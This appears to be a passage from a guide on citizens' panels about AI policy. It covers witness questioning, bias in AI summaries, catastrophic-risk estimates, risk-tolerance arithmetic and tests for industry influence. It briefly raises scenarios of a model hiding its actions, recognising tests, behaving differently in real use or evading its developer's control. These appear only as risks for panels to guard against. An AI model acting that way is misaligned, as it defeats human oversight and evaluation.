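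A panel would need about six and a half hours to use the first three procedures on three disputed questions, recall witnesses once and hear one extra witness. That is a sixth of the 40 hours that members had in Snohomish County. This is a lot of time to take from drafting, and a convener who can't spare it should schedule fewer talks rather than shorten the questioning.

### Testing one claim

The claim "If we slow down, a rival wins" combines several facts with some forecasts and a value judgement, and each part would need support from witnesses with different expertise. Members can begin by asking who "we" are, who the rival is and what the rival would win. The claim could mean that an American company would lose customers to another American company, or that China would gain a military advantage.

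| Question for the witness | Type | Who could help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How far behind are the rival's released models? | Fact | Outside testers |
| How far behind are its unreleased models? | Fact | The rival, and perhaps intelligence agencies |
| How long did earlier safety rules delay your releases? | Fact | The company's records, checked by an evaluator |
| By how many months would this proposal delay you? | Forecast | The company and a critic who has studied the proposal |
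| Would the rival speed up, carry on or slow down too? | Forecast | Specialists on the rival's government and industry |
| Could the rival catch up anyway, by copying or theft? | Forecast | Security specialists |
| How much extra risk of a disaster would you accept to stay ahead? | Value | Members, after hearing from witnesses who disagree |
| Would coming second be worse than an accident caused by haste? | Value | Members |

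Suppose a developer's policy director tells a panel that compulsory outside testing would let a foreign rival win. A member asks how long the tests would take, and the director says three months. Another asks how far behind the rival is, and the director says eight months. On these figures, even a rival that did not slow down would still be five months behind after the first delay.

The director might fairly reply that every new model would have to wait, so three releases in a row would add nine months of delay and the lead would be gone. The original claim is now specific enough for members to examine. If testing adds three months to every release and the rival keeps its pace, the company could lose its lead by the third. Members might ask whether testers could start during training, or whether six weeks would be enough. Three six-week delays would total four and a half months, leaving the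 company with a lead of three and a half months.

Critics of the industry should have to answer the same questions. A campaigner who says the rival would slow down too is also making a forecast, and members should ask what the rival has done in similar cases. If nobody knows, members can vote on a conditional recommendation, such as three months of testing if the rival's government accepts similar rules and six weeks if it does not.

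Members can separate facts from values and still question experts about the facts. The philosopher Thomas Christiano has proposed that citizens decide the aims of policy and experts work out the means. Roberts and colleagues note that critics object that citizens rightly care about means as well. For example, a member who thinks outside testing matters might still reject a version that gave a government agency secret access to everyone's conversations. The labels in the table are useful mainly because they show members what sort of answer to expect. Members can then tell that a witness has not answered a question of value by citing a statistic, or a question about the future by saying "everybody knows".

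### AI tools inside the panel

When a panel on AI uses a chatbot to explain terms to members or summarise their table discussions, it relies on a product made by a company with an interest in the panel's outcome. This matters even if the company doesn't intend to influence members, because those who get clear and friendly explanations from a chatbot all weekend may come to trust the product they are supposed to judge.

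The Belgian organisers took this risk when they tried out automatic transcripts and summaries made with Microsoft and OpenAI products. The Swiss assembly chose to work without AI, although it met at a university centre that builds its own model. Working by hand is slower, but it meant nobody could say that a language model had written the citizens' conclusions. A panel on another subject, such as pensions, might reasonably decide differently.

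Summaries are riskier than transcripts because they have to leave things out. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected written opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 language models summarise them. In a closer study of two of the questions, with 1,000 opinions each, they asked participants whether they thought their view differed from most people's. They then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

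All the models represented the self-described minority less well. The gap was up to 0.08 on a question about tariffs and about 0.02 on one about how AI changes life. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 in overall score. When the researchers instead used software to pick out unusual opinions, most models also did worse on those, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. Groups of opinions picked at random showed almost no gap, so the minority's smaller size does not explain the result.

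People who felt they were in the minority often wrote hesitantly, saying, for example, that they were unsure and wanted more data. The software mostly flagged different opinions as unusual, those whose writers gave reasons that hardly anyone else had given. A panel needs both kinds of contribution, because the member who is unsure whether a developer's claim is true and the one who raises an odd objection are the most likely to notice a slant. A summary that leaves them out makes the panel look more convinced than it was.

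These numbers are better read as a reason to check summaries than as an estimate of how much a panel would lose. Another AI model, trained on human ratings, did the scoring, and it agreed only moderately with people (a correlation of about 0.48). The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A table of eight people also gives a model much less to condense than 1,000 written opinions do.

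*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that language models may also neglect speakers because of when they speak rather than what they say. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no meaningful effect of order in its own material, so the problem may depend on the model or the kind of text. The parliamentary study also distinguishes leaving a group out from misrepresenting its position, and it treats unequal accuracy between languages as a further bias. A convener whose members speak French and Dutch should check for all of these problems, because the French summary may be accurate even if the Dutch one is not.

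AI tools may also affect who takes part. In a survey experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI and expected it to be of lower quality. People who saw AI as risky were the most reluctant. This matters more for a panel about AI than for most others, because it could keep away some of the people with the strongest doubts about the subject. A convener who wants to use such tools should therefore make them optional for members.

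A chatbot that answers members' questions could also sway their opinions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a benchmark, based on deliberative polls, for language models' influence on their users' views. Such polls are a sensible place to look for a standard, but a chatbot that moves people in the same direction as a poll is only as fair as that poll's programme.

A cautious convener could let software transcribe discussions, with members' consent and a person to correct the text, and leave summaries and explanations to people. If the budget makes an AI summary unavoidable, each member should spend ten minutes looking for their own main point in it and mark anything missing or distorted. A note-taker from the table would then correct the summary before anyone drafts from it. The final report should name the tool, its developer and the tasks the tool performed. The audit of witnesses should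 also name the developer.

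## Putting catastrophic risk before a panel

Catastrophic risk from AI is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. If a convener gives a weekend to this subject, critics will say the panel is doing publicity for AI developers, but if the convener leaves it out, they may say the panel is protecting those developers.

### Does talk of catastrophe help the developers?

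In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, four researchers known for criticizing language models, objected to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that its warnings about imagined future minds drew attention away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement looked like confirmation to anyone who already shared the four researchers' view.

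The suspicion that AI companies warn of catastrophe out of self-interest makes commercial sense. A company that warns that its product might end the world also tells investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Nobody can sue over a disaster that hasn't happened yet. If only a few companies understand the danger, governments will probably ask them to help write the rules. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models.

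The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the campaign group behind the open letter, suspects the reverse. He told The Guardian in May 2024 that industry lobbying had turned attention away from extinction and towards a much broader list of concerns, and compared this to the tobacco companies' success in delaying rules on smoking. On this view, it is safer for a developer if a panel discusses present harms. A panel that worries about bias or false information will ask for audits, labels and school lessons, and the company can accept all of these and still build its next model. Few other dangers give a panel as strong a reason as extinction does to oppose building that model.

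Industry's own contribution to the AI Fringe, a week of public discussions held alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, supports Tegmark. The industry chapter of the event's report, *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, calls existential risks important but places them "outside the general public's sphere of influence". Its contributors wanted the government to prioritise public concerns about AI's present effects, in order to promote adoption, and to make its own provisions for the larger risks. That would leave some of the most important decisions about AI to governments and companies.

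But the civil society groups in the same report, which had no products to protect, also wanted less emphasis on frontier models. They thought the planned focus of Britain's AI Safety Institute was too narrow, because many risks appear only when a hospital, a government or a social media platform uses a system. So a preference for focusing on present harms is not a reliable sign of industry influence.

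The view that warnings of catastrophic AI risk are marketing has become less convincing since 2023. AI company employees have petitioned the US government to back an international slowdown, which could cost many of them money. But people's motives for giving a warning do not settle whether it is true.

A convener can learn more from the remedy a witness proposes than from how much danger the witness describes. If a developer's employee describes a catastrophe and concludes that responsible companies must build the technology first, the testimony supports the employer's business plan. A witness who asks for a limit that would bind the employer has less to gain. Members should still ask whether the limit would hurt smaller rivals more than the employer, as Ng suspects.

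### The People's Panel on AI

The British panel of November 2023 came closer to considering catastrophic risk than any other national panel in this period, because its members followed a summit about it. The government held the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and its main theme was the risks of frontier models. The AI Fringe ran from 30 October to 3 November and aimed to widen the discussion beyond that theme. The idea of having citizens review both events came from a podcast about citizens' juries and Oregon's ballot reviews, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI*. Connected by Data put the project together in six weeks.

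Twelve people met on Zoom for two hours the week before and then began four days in London. Hopkins Van Mil, a consultancy, ran the discussions. The final list has only 11 names, so each person makes up 9 per cent of the panel. Its conclusions therefore show what a few people from across England thought after a busy week, rather than national opinion.

The Mozilla Foundation was the panel's main funder, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public and the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery also supported it. None of them is a frontier developer, though two have links to Google. Mozilla's browser company gets most of its income from Google's payments for search traffic, and a philanthropic body set up by Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, funded the Accelerate Programme. Mozilla also had a position on catastrophic risk. On 31 October,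 the panel's first day in London, it published an open letter disputing the claim that only tight, proprietary control of AI models could protect society from large-scale harm. There is no sign that Mozilla used its money to influence the panel's programme, but members should have known about the letter.

The Fringe's finances are less clear. Faculty (2023), an AI company, called itself a "proud sponsor" in an invitation to a cocktail evening. In *Secretary of State speech to AI Fringe*, Donelan (2023), then technology secretary, thanked Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy, for putting on the events. The AI Fringe lists Google DeepMind, Accenture and Workday among its partners, along with university research bodies and charities, but gives no amounts. Companies with an interest in AI therefore helped stage the sessions that panel members attended, although no developer appears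 among the panel's own funders.

Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) describes the Thursday, when members began with Fringe sessions on the future of work and then watched a recording of the summit's closing session, in which working groups reported their conclusions. In the afternoon they talked with four experts: Katie Arthur from the government's technology department, Martin Tisné of the philanthropic group Luminate, Jack Stilgoe of the research programme Responsible AI UK, and Abigail Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work. None of the four came from a frontier developer or from an organisation devoted to catastrophic risk. The day ended with a Fringe discussion on democracy, whose speakers included people from Adobe, UNESCO and Stanford University.

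*AI Fringe Day 4* (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, 2023) also lists a session on AI safety cultures that day, but Connected by Data does not include it among the sessions the panel attended. So on the Thursday, the members' main source on frontier risk was a recording of people they could not question. Earlier in the week, they had tried generative AI tools and talked one to one with scientists about their hopes and fears.

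On the Friday morning, members reviewed what they had heard and agreed on seven recommendations. Davies (2023) reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* that they were glad the summit's declaration recognised the importance of safety, and that they liked the comparisons with the nuclear industry and airlines. They wanted to hear more about "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction", climate change, the power of technologists and the harm that AI already does, particularly through social media. Their requests covered both present harm and future catastrophe, which people treat as rivals for attention in public debate.

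The panel's first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would bring together citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of the global south, but it did not specify the body's powers. In discussion, members had wanted binding rules, and one asked, "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" Such a body might reduce catastrophic risk considerably if it could inspect and punish, but it would do very little if it only held meetings. With a few more hours, the panel might have specified which kind of body its members wanted.

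None of the seven recommendations mentions weapons, loss of control or extinction, so the request for safety systems against mass destruction went no further than the review. The closest recommendation is for transparency, and it includes a "black box flight recorder" for AI models, which would protect companies' secrets until something went wrong. Flight recorders make aviation safer because investigators can use what they learn from one crash to prevent others. A recorder for AI would be useful in the same way after small accidents and near misses, but after a catastrophe there may be nobody able to learn from it.

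Connected by Data published an independent evaluation of the panel. On the Thursday of the panel, before anyone had written a recommendation, the evaluator called the project "highly ambitious" and praised the team and members for their energy and flexibility. Those comments concern how the process ran, not whether members had heard enough about frontier models. Connected by Data itself was pleased that members could offer informed views after about six hours of discussion. That may be true of social media or work, where people can draw on their own experience, but six hours spread over all of AI leaves very little time for a danger that nobody has experienced.

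One facilitator reported that several members left with fewer fears and a more positive attitude, having moved "beyond the hype" to AI's everyday effects. If the fears concerned present uses of AI, learning about those uses was a good way to correct them. But members would have learned little from this about the safety of future models.

### Two American exercises

OpenAI played a small but unusual part in the ranking of AI risks. It agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning that it would attend a discussion with participants and respond to the findings. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023) describes the design and results. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans, matched to the census by age, sex, income and region, completed a sentence about what they wanted to make sure of so that AI would be safe for the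 public. They chose between two possible endings at a time and could add their own. The exercise was a survey rather than a panel, because participants heard no witnesses and did not deliberate.

Software scored each statement from its wins and losses, so that one that won about half its contests would get about 50. The organisers had written 92 of the 136 statements and participants had written 44, including all of the top five. The highest score, 67, went to a statement that people should fully understand AI and not rely too much on something they don't understand. The lowest, 20, went to one about getting rid of regulations and letting AI "run wild".

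The statement "AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons" scored 35, the third lowest of 136 statements. The low score doesn't clearly show that people rejected catastrophic risk, because the statement makes two claims, and a person might think AI is dangerous without wanting it regulated like nuclear weapons. The scores also come from comparing pairs of statements, so they measure only which statements people prefer, and a statement could rank near the bottom even if everyone agreed with all 136.

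The organisers then sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, understanding and governance ranked highest, which led the Collective Intelligence Project to conclude that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. "Advanced AI", which covered AI taking over or developing a survival instinct, came sixth. Four of the categories concern how to govern AI. Among the other 11, which concern types of harm, advanced AI came third, behind misuse and poor performance and ahead of jobs, discrimination and privacy.

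Even that ranking may understate the concern, because the sorting split catastrophic risk across categories. Biological weapons, for example, came under misuse. In the later discussion with OpenAI, one of the six participants feared that AI would become better than people at every decision, that governments would rely on it, and that people would "lose control over our life". The organisers treated this as a worry about overreliance, but some researchers would call it a gradual form of the loss of control covered by the advanced AI category.

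The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, giving the example of a participant's view that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. They wanted results that could lead to tests of language models, and no test can show whether a model ought to exist. Removing such statements meant that the strongest objection to AI could not be scored.

In its response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and described programmes it was already running. It made no dated commitment and did not mention the results on advanced AI. The project's funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives much of its money to work on threats to humanity's survival, but the panel did not put catastrophic risk first.

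In the name of the US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, "high risk" referred to particular uses of AI, not to catastrophe. George Washington University's *Public Opinion on AI* lists the uses that members considered as administrative, health, search and face recognition systems. These can seriously harm the people they misjudge, for example by denying someone a benefit or leading the police to the wrong person. The EU's AI Act similarly applies "high-risk" to certain uses of AI rather than to the most powerful models.

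The assembly lasted eight days and, according to Brookings, emphasized transparency, accountability and responsible use. Baobao Zhang, who ran it, did have frontier developers in mind. In Tech Policy Press, Zhang pointed to Sam Altman's return as head of OpenAI, after its board had dismissed him, as proof that a few executives have the final say over decisions that affect billions of people. But the assembly's title alone doesn't make it evidence of what Americans think about extinction, or of their lack of interest in it.

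### Switzerland and Belgium

In the survey before the Swiss assembly, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly's proposals hardly address this concern. The closest they come is in the preamble, where members asked for limits on the decisions that AI may take autonomously, but this request could equally apply to software that rejects loan applications.

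The survey and the assembly involved different groups, so comparing them cannot show whether the programme reduced members' worries. All 40 members had volunteered to spend four days on AI, which most of the 734 respondents had not. A random sample of 40 respondents would have included about 25 who shared the concern, though chance alone could have made the number anything from 19 to 31. Volunteers may also have been more or less worried than others. The members had answered the same questionnaire before the assembly, so the organisers could settle this by publishing the members' answers separately.

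Even if the members were as worried as everyone else, the programme could explain the gap, because none of its named speakers is known for work on loss of control. Members write proposals about subjects for which someone has shown them possible measures. A person who fears uncontrollable AI but has never heard of outside testing, limits on computing power or emergency shutdown plans will probably write only a general sentence about it in a preamble.

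The Belgian members came close to addressing catastrophic risk, but none of their nine messages proposed a measure against it. Their poem compared AI to TNT, and they wanted global agreements on AI, which would be essential for preventing a catastrophe because a dangerous model could do damage far from the country that built it. But they discussed these agreements mainly in terms of competition.

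They also wanted more human involvement in decisions than the AI Act requires. This protects people from a machine's mistakes as long as the machine does what its operators tell it. For example, a doctor who must approve a diagnosis can overrule a bad one. But human approval would not stop a model that hid what it was doing, or an operator who wanted to use it to make a weapon. A convener whose panel recommends "human oversight" should ask members which of these problems they mean, because each needs different measures. Human approval takes staff time in every hospital, while controlling a frontier model requires monitoring inside the developer.

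None of these conveners asked its panel what to do about catastrophic risk. The subject's absence from the reports is therefore weak evidence about what members thought, and it doesn't show that developers kept the subject out. Limited time, the choice of speakers and an interest in everyday problems would be enough to explain it. A panel that takes up the subject will immediately face a problem the others avoided, because experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

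### Presenting estimates that differ a hundredfold

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of specialists, collected answers from 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a tournament in which AI specialists debated with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. In a 2025 interview, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and has since warned about AI, told an interviewer there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction within three decades.

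| Who | What they estimated | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity | Within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Hinton, 2024 | Human extinction caused by AI | Within 30 years | 10–20% |
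| Amodei, 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, considered AI less likely than an asteroid to cause human extinction. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has declined to give a number, saying only that the risk isn't zero. Estimates from people inside the companies span almost the whole range. These people may know about unpublished tests, but they also chose to work there, and many own shares. All these estimates predate the models of 2026, so a convener should ask each witness for a new one in the month of the panel.

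The rows of the table can't be compared directly, because they concern different events and different dates. Even small changes in wording can affect the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance, and others about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. The median was 5 per cent for the broad question and 10 per cent for the narrow one, although the outcome in the narrow question is included in the broad one and so can't be more likely. Panel members who see this will understand that such numbers are rough expressions of worry rather than measurements.

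In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a useful forecast needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, and that neither exists for extinction by AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, but nobody has ever built a superhuman AI. If they are right, even an honest average of expert opinion would give panel members false confidence. The panel should hear this argument before it sees any risk estimates.

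More debate between experts may not help much. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, to look for the source of their disagreement. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer, but the best candidate would have closed only about 5 per cent of the gap. The sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly, with time for people to react. The participants knew the subject well and argued for weeks without settling the matter, so a panel will not settle it in a weekend.

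A panel can still learn from a disagreement it can't resolve. The convener could invite one witness from each end of the range and one who rejects such numbers altogether, and ask all three what event they have in mind, which steps would lead to it and what they would expect to see in the next two years if they were wrong. Members should then see the full spread of the researchers' answers rather than an average, because the median alone would not show how worried many of them were. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the mean is almost three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more.

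### Asking what risk members would accept

Suppose a government asks a panel of 40, "On what conditions, if any, should companies be allowed to use models more capable than today's?" The risk is extinction or permanent loss of human control. Members can set a limit on this risk without knowing how likely such a disaster is, and they can say what proof they would want from the people who create the risk.

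After hearing the witnesses, members vote privately on the highest chance of such a disaster they would accept over ten years from all models combined. They also discuss what they would get in return, because someone who expects AI to cure diseases may reasonably accept more risk than someone who expects only better chatbots. The votes below are invented.

| Highest acceptable chance over ten years | Votes |
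|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 |
| 1 in 100 | 8 |

The panel should use the median, which is 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 1 in 425, but the eight most permissive members account for 85 per cent of it. The report should print the whole table whichever figure the panel uses, because the eight members who would accept no risk are in effect voting against more capable models.

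If companies have 20 such models in use each year, ten years make 200 model-years, so to stay within this limit each model's chance of disaster must be no more than about 1 in 200,000 per year. Members of the People's Panel liked the comparison with nuclear power, so the panel might compare this figure with the US nuclear regulator's benchmark of one case of serious damage to a reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. If each model only met that benchmark, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years would be 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent, which is 20 times the panel's limit. A damaged reactor is also a much smaller disaster than extinction, so members have good reason to be stricter than the regulator.

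The next step is to compare the limit with the experts' estimates. If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the sceptics' 0.12 per cent comes to about 1 in 6,000 per decade, which is well within the limit. The worried group's 20 per cent comes to nearly 3 per cent per decade, almost 30 times the limit. So whether companies may go ahead depends on which group is right, which the panel can't find out.

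Members can decide who should bear the consequences of not knowing whether a model is safe, because that is a choice between values. If developers must prove that a model is safe enough, disagreement among qualified experts means the developers have not done so and must wait. If the government must prove that the model is dangerous, the same disagreement means the company may proceed. Waiting could delay useful medicines or let a rival country take the lead, though Landemore and Tang's proposal is meant to reduce the second risk by getting rivals to wait together. If the company proceeds and the model turns out to be dangerous, the mistake might be impossible to correct.

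Members who put the burden on developers then have to say what would count as proof. Testing alone can't be enough for a limit as low as 1 in 200,000. As a rule of thumb, if *n* realistic and independent tests produce no failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. The developer would therefore need 600,000 tests without a failure, each as demanding as a year of real use, and would have to be sure that the model did not recognise them as tests.

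A developer might reply that it has several safeguards. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, and for unrelated reasons, all three will fail together only once in a million attempts. But if one attempt in 1,000 exploits a weakness that all three share, they will fail together at least once in 1,000 attempts. Panel members can follow this arithmetic without understanding how any of the safeguards works, and can then ask an outside evaluator what could defeat all of them at once.

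| Evidence a panel might require | What would still be uncertain |
|---|---|
| A risk report from the developer | Whether it overlooked or withheld something |
| Outside tests of the finished model | Whether the model behaves differently in real use |
| Outside inspection of safeguards during internal use | Whether they would hold for a more capable model |
| A plan for shutting the model down, with a rehearsal | Whether anyone would notice the problem in time |

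Members could require all four and add a date when permission expires. They should also say what kind of reassurance they want. METR, for instance, thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities. That reason would not satisfy a panel that wanted proof of good safeguards.

One weakness of this method is that people find very small probabilities hard to imagine. Many would feel much the same about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and a comparison with nuclear power could pull their answers towards whatever figure the nuclear industry uses. The organisers could give half the members a different comparison and see whether the votes differ. If they differ widely, the panel should drop the number and state its limit in words, such as "no model whose developer cannot explain how it would stay in control".

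Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies less to measures that make sense at both ends of the range. Before the final vote, members could consider each proposal twice, once assuming the sceptics are right and once assuming the worried group is. Compulsory reporting of serious incidents costs little and would probably pass both times. A ban on training larger models might pass only on the worried group's assumption. The panel could recommend measures that pass both times unconditionally and attach a trigger to those that pass only on the worried group's assumption. For example, a ban could take effect if an outside evaluator finds that a model has evaded its developer's control.

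## Judging whether a panel's conclusions reflect industry influence

A panel's final report usually shows what the members recommended, but not how they reached those recommendations. If the recommendations resemble what the industry wants, critics may conclude that the industry influenced the panel, and the convener can answer that sensible people considered the matter and agreed with the industry. Petit and Oleart have made the most detailed case for the critics, based on the European panel on virtual worlds and the Belgian panel on AI.

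### The citizenwashing argument

Their argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Large technology companies helped to shape the EU's digital policy.
2. The organisers framed both panels in line with that policy.
3. Because of this framing, the members reached conclusions that largely matched the policy.
4. The institutions presented these conclusions as the voice of ordinary citizens.
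5. Therefore, the panels gave a policy shaped by industry a democratic legitimacy it had not earned.

Petit and Oleart accept that agreement between a panel and official policy is not a problem in itself, but they think it becomes suspicious when the companies affected by the policy have lobbied heavily over it. The companies they have in mind are Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon.

The evidence for the first premise comes from other people's research, including reports by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The premise is plausible, but companies that influence a law don't always get the law they want. The AI Act imposes duties on some of the companies that lobbied over it, so a panel that agreed with the Act would not necessarily agree with Microsoft. The wording of the panels' questions supports the second premise well.

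The third premise is the weakest because it combines two claims, that the conclusions matched the policy and that the framing caused the match. An observer can see the framing and the result, but not what the panel would have written without the framing.

The conclusion also depends on whether the public heard about the panel. In Belgium the organisers invited the press every weekend, but very few journalists came. A panel that so few people noticed can't have given EU policy much legitimacy. Nor did it raise its own members' average trust in the European institutions, which slipped from 3.5 to 3.4 out of 5. The worry is more serious if panels become routine. Petit and Oleart count at least nine research projects on deliberative democracy, launched between 2023 and 2025, to which the EU has allocated more than 25 million euros. They object to a version of deliberative democracy that avoids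 conflict and leaves out parties, trade unions and campaign groups, not to deliberative democracy as such.

Under the definition they use, citizenwashing also means that the organiser never seriously considers the citizens' input. The timing of the Belgian panel gives this charge some support. The EU institutions reached agreement on the AI Act on 9 December 2023, 11 weeks before the members first met, so nothing the members said could have changed it. But the organisers also hoped to inform the EU's strategic agenda for 2024–2029, which had not been finalised when the panel handed over its report.

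### How the observers worked

Petit and Oleart took field notes at every session of both panels, interviewed organisers, and talked to moderators and members. One of them grouped key terms and aims from the recommendations into themes, and the other reviewed the result. They recorded every expert's employer, role and sector in a database.

This method is good at finding what organisers leave out of their own reports, such as the late change of speakers in Belgium, but less good at establishing causes. In Belgium the observers could follow only the French-speaking working groups, although 35 of the 60 members spoke Dutch. They say that many sessions were translated plenaries and that similar arguments and proposals emerged in both languages. This gives some reassurance about what the Dutch-speaking groups concluded, but does not show how they reached those conclusions.

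The coding also has a weakness, because someone who reviews a colleague's themes is less likely to disagree with them than someone who codes the text without seeing them first. Both observers also approached the panels with the idea of citizenwashing in mind, and Oleart had already criticised earlier EU panels in print. Their conclusions may still be right, but a second team with a different outlook should code the same texts.

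### Why the text of a report cannot settle the question

A panel might recommend more public investment in AI for several reasons, and the wording could be the same in each case. The members may have heard only from people who would receive the money, or they may have heard a fair case on both sides and decided the investment was worthwhile. They may also have absorbed the industry's view from the news before they arrived, in which case the industry influenced the recommendation but the panel's organisers did not.

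Probability can show how strongly a recommendation suggests that a panel's information was slanted. Let *a* be the chance that a panel with balanced information makes the recommendation, and *b* the chance that a panel with slanted information does. Seeing the recommendation multiplies the odds that the information was slanted by *b*/*a*. If 80 per cent of balanced panels and 95 per cent of slanted ones would ask for more investment, that request raises the odds by a factor of only 1.19. Someone who initially put the probability of a slant at 50 per cent should now put it at 54 per cent.

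Suppose that the same panel also condemns monopolies, which half of balanced panels would do but only 20 per cent of slanted ones. This multiplies the odds of a slant by 0.4, and the probability falls to 32 per cent. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the two recommendations as independent, which they may not be. But it shows why a recommendation that almost any panel would make is very weak evidence of a slant, however well it suits the industry.

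### Five tests

Comparing members' views before and after the panel can rule out some influence, because speakers cannot have talked members into something they already believed. The Belgian members already believed that AI was good for the economy when they arrived, so their call for investment can be explained without slanted speakers. It is more suspicious that their worry about jobs faded after a programme without trade unions. The organisers asked only about general attitudes, so nobody knows what members thought about monopolies or deepfakes at the start. A convener could record such views by including a dozen likely proposals in the first questionnaire.

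Another test is to compare the recommendations with positions that developers published before the panel met. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes useful examples from US Senate hearings. Sam Altman of OpenAI hoped that AI would one day help with climate change and cancer. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for specific uses of AI, not for the technology itself. The Belgian report also uses the image of a genie, and the panel's members had hopes similar to Altman's for medicine and nuclear fusion.

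IBM's position also makes the members' demand for stricter rules on deepfakes seem less hostile to industry, since those rules would apply to a specific use. However, American testimony is only a rough guide to what companies wanted in Brussels, and their lobbying papers on the AI Act would be a better one. Any claim of industry influence also has to specify which companies it means. The Belgian members, for example, wanted a European search engine and social network, which would suit European start-ups but not Google or Meta.

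Conclusions that a panel's convener did not want are evidence that the convener did not control the result. In its press release *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* (2024), the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, which convened the panel, admitted "some distance" between citizens' concerns and the AI Act, whose negotiations it had just concluded. It named deepfakes and the environment as the main gaps. It also said that the Act does not mention AI's environmental impact, which is an overstatement because the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy consumption.

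A convener that fully controlled the panel would probably not have arranged for this criticism. However, the criticism did the convener little harm once the Act was agreed, and publicising it made the panel look independent. A panel can also annoy a government without annoying any company, so this test detects the convener's influence better than the industry's.

Missing topics are easiest to spot with a list drawn up before reading the report, for instance from the contents of the AI Act. The Belgian members' nine messages do not cover discrimination by algorithms or police use of AI, which were prominent in the debate over the Act. They also leave out the workers who label training data and the possibility of pausing the development of more powerful models. Developers would gain from the last two omissions, but the omission of police use is more convenient for governments. Lack of time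 could also explain the gaps, since the members wrote that they could discuss human involvement in detail only for medicine and defence.

The remaining test is to compare panels that heard different witnesses. The Swiss organisers named no company speakers, yet the panel's members also asked for lasting public funding for AI research and left with a more favourable view of AI. Both results can therefore occur without company speakers. The comparison is rough because the Swiss panel's host develops AI itself and the two panels differed in country, year and question.

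### The Belgian panel's nine messages

The table gives rough ratings, on two of the tests, for each message in the report by the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union. Another reader might reasonably rate some messages differently.

| Message | Main demands | Fit with developers' interests | Awkward for the convener? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | AI that helps people without replacing them; more training, perhaps funded by a robot tax | Good, except for the tax | No |
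| Learning to handle AI | School lessons and campaigns; payment for artists whose work AI draws on | Good on lessons, poor on payment | No |
| Economic system | Action against monopolies; several European AI companies; a tax only on profits from AI | Poor for the largest developers, better for European ones | No |
| Research | More money for researchers, start-ups and computing infrastructure | Good | No |
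| Environment | Assessment of every use of AI, with fines for suppliers that fail | Poor | Yes, it points to a gap in EU policy |
| Deepfakes | High-risk status under the AI Act; penalties; labels | Mixed: costly, but limited to one use | Yes, it contradicts the Act |
| The EU's position | More investment; verification of training data; power to remove AI systems from the market | Good on investment, poor on controls | Slightly, it calls EU decisions slow |
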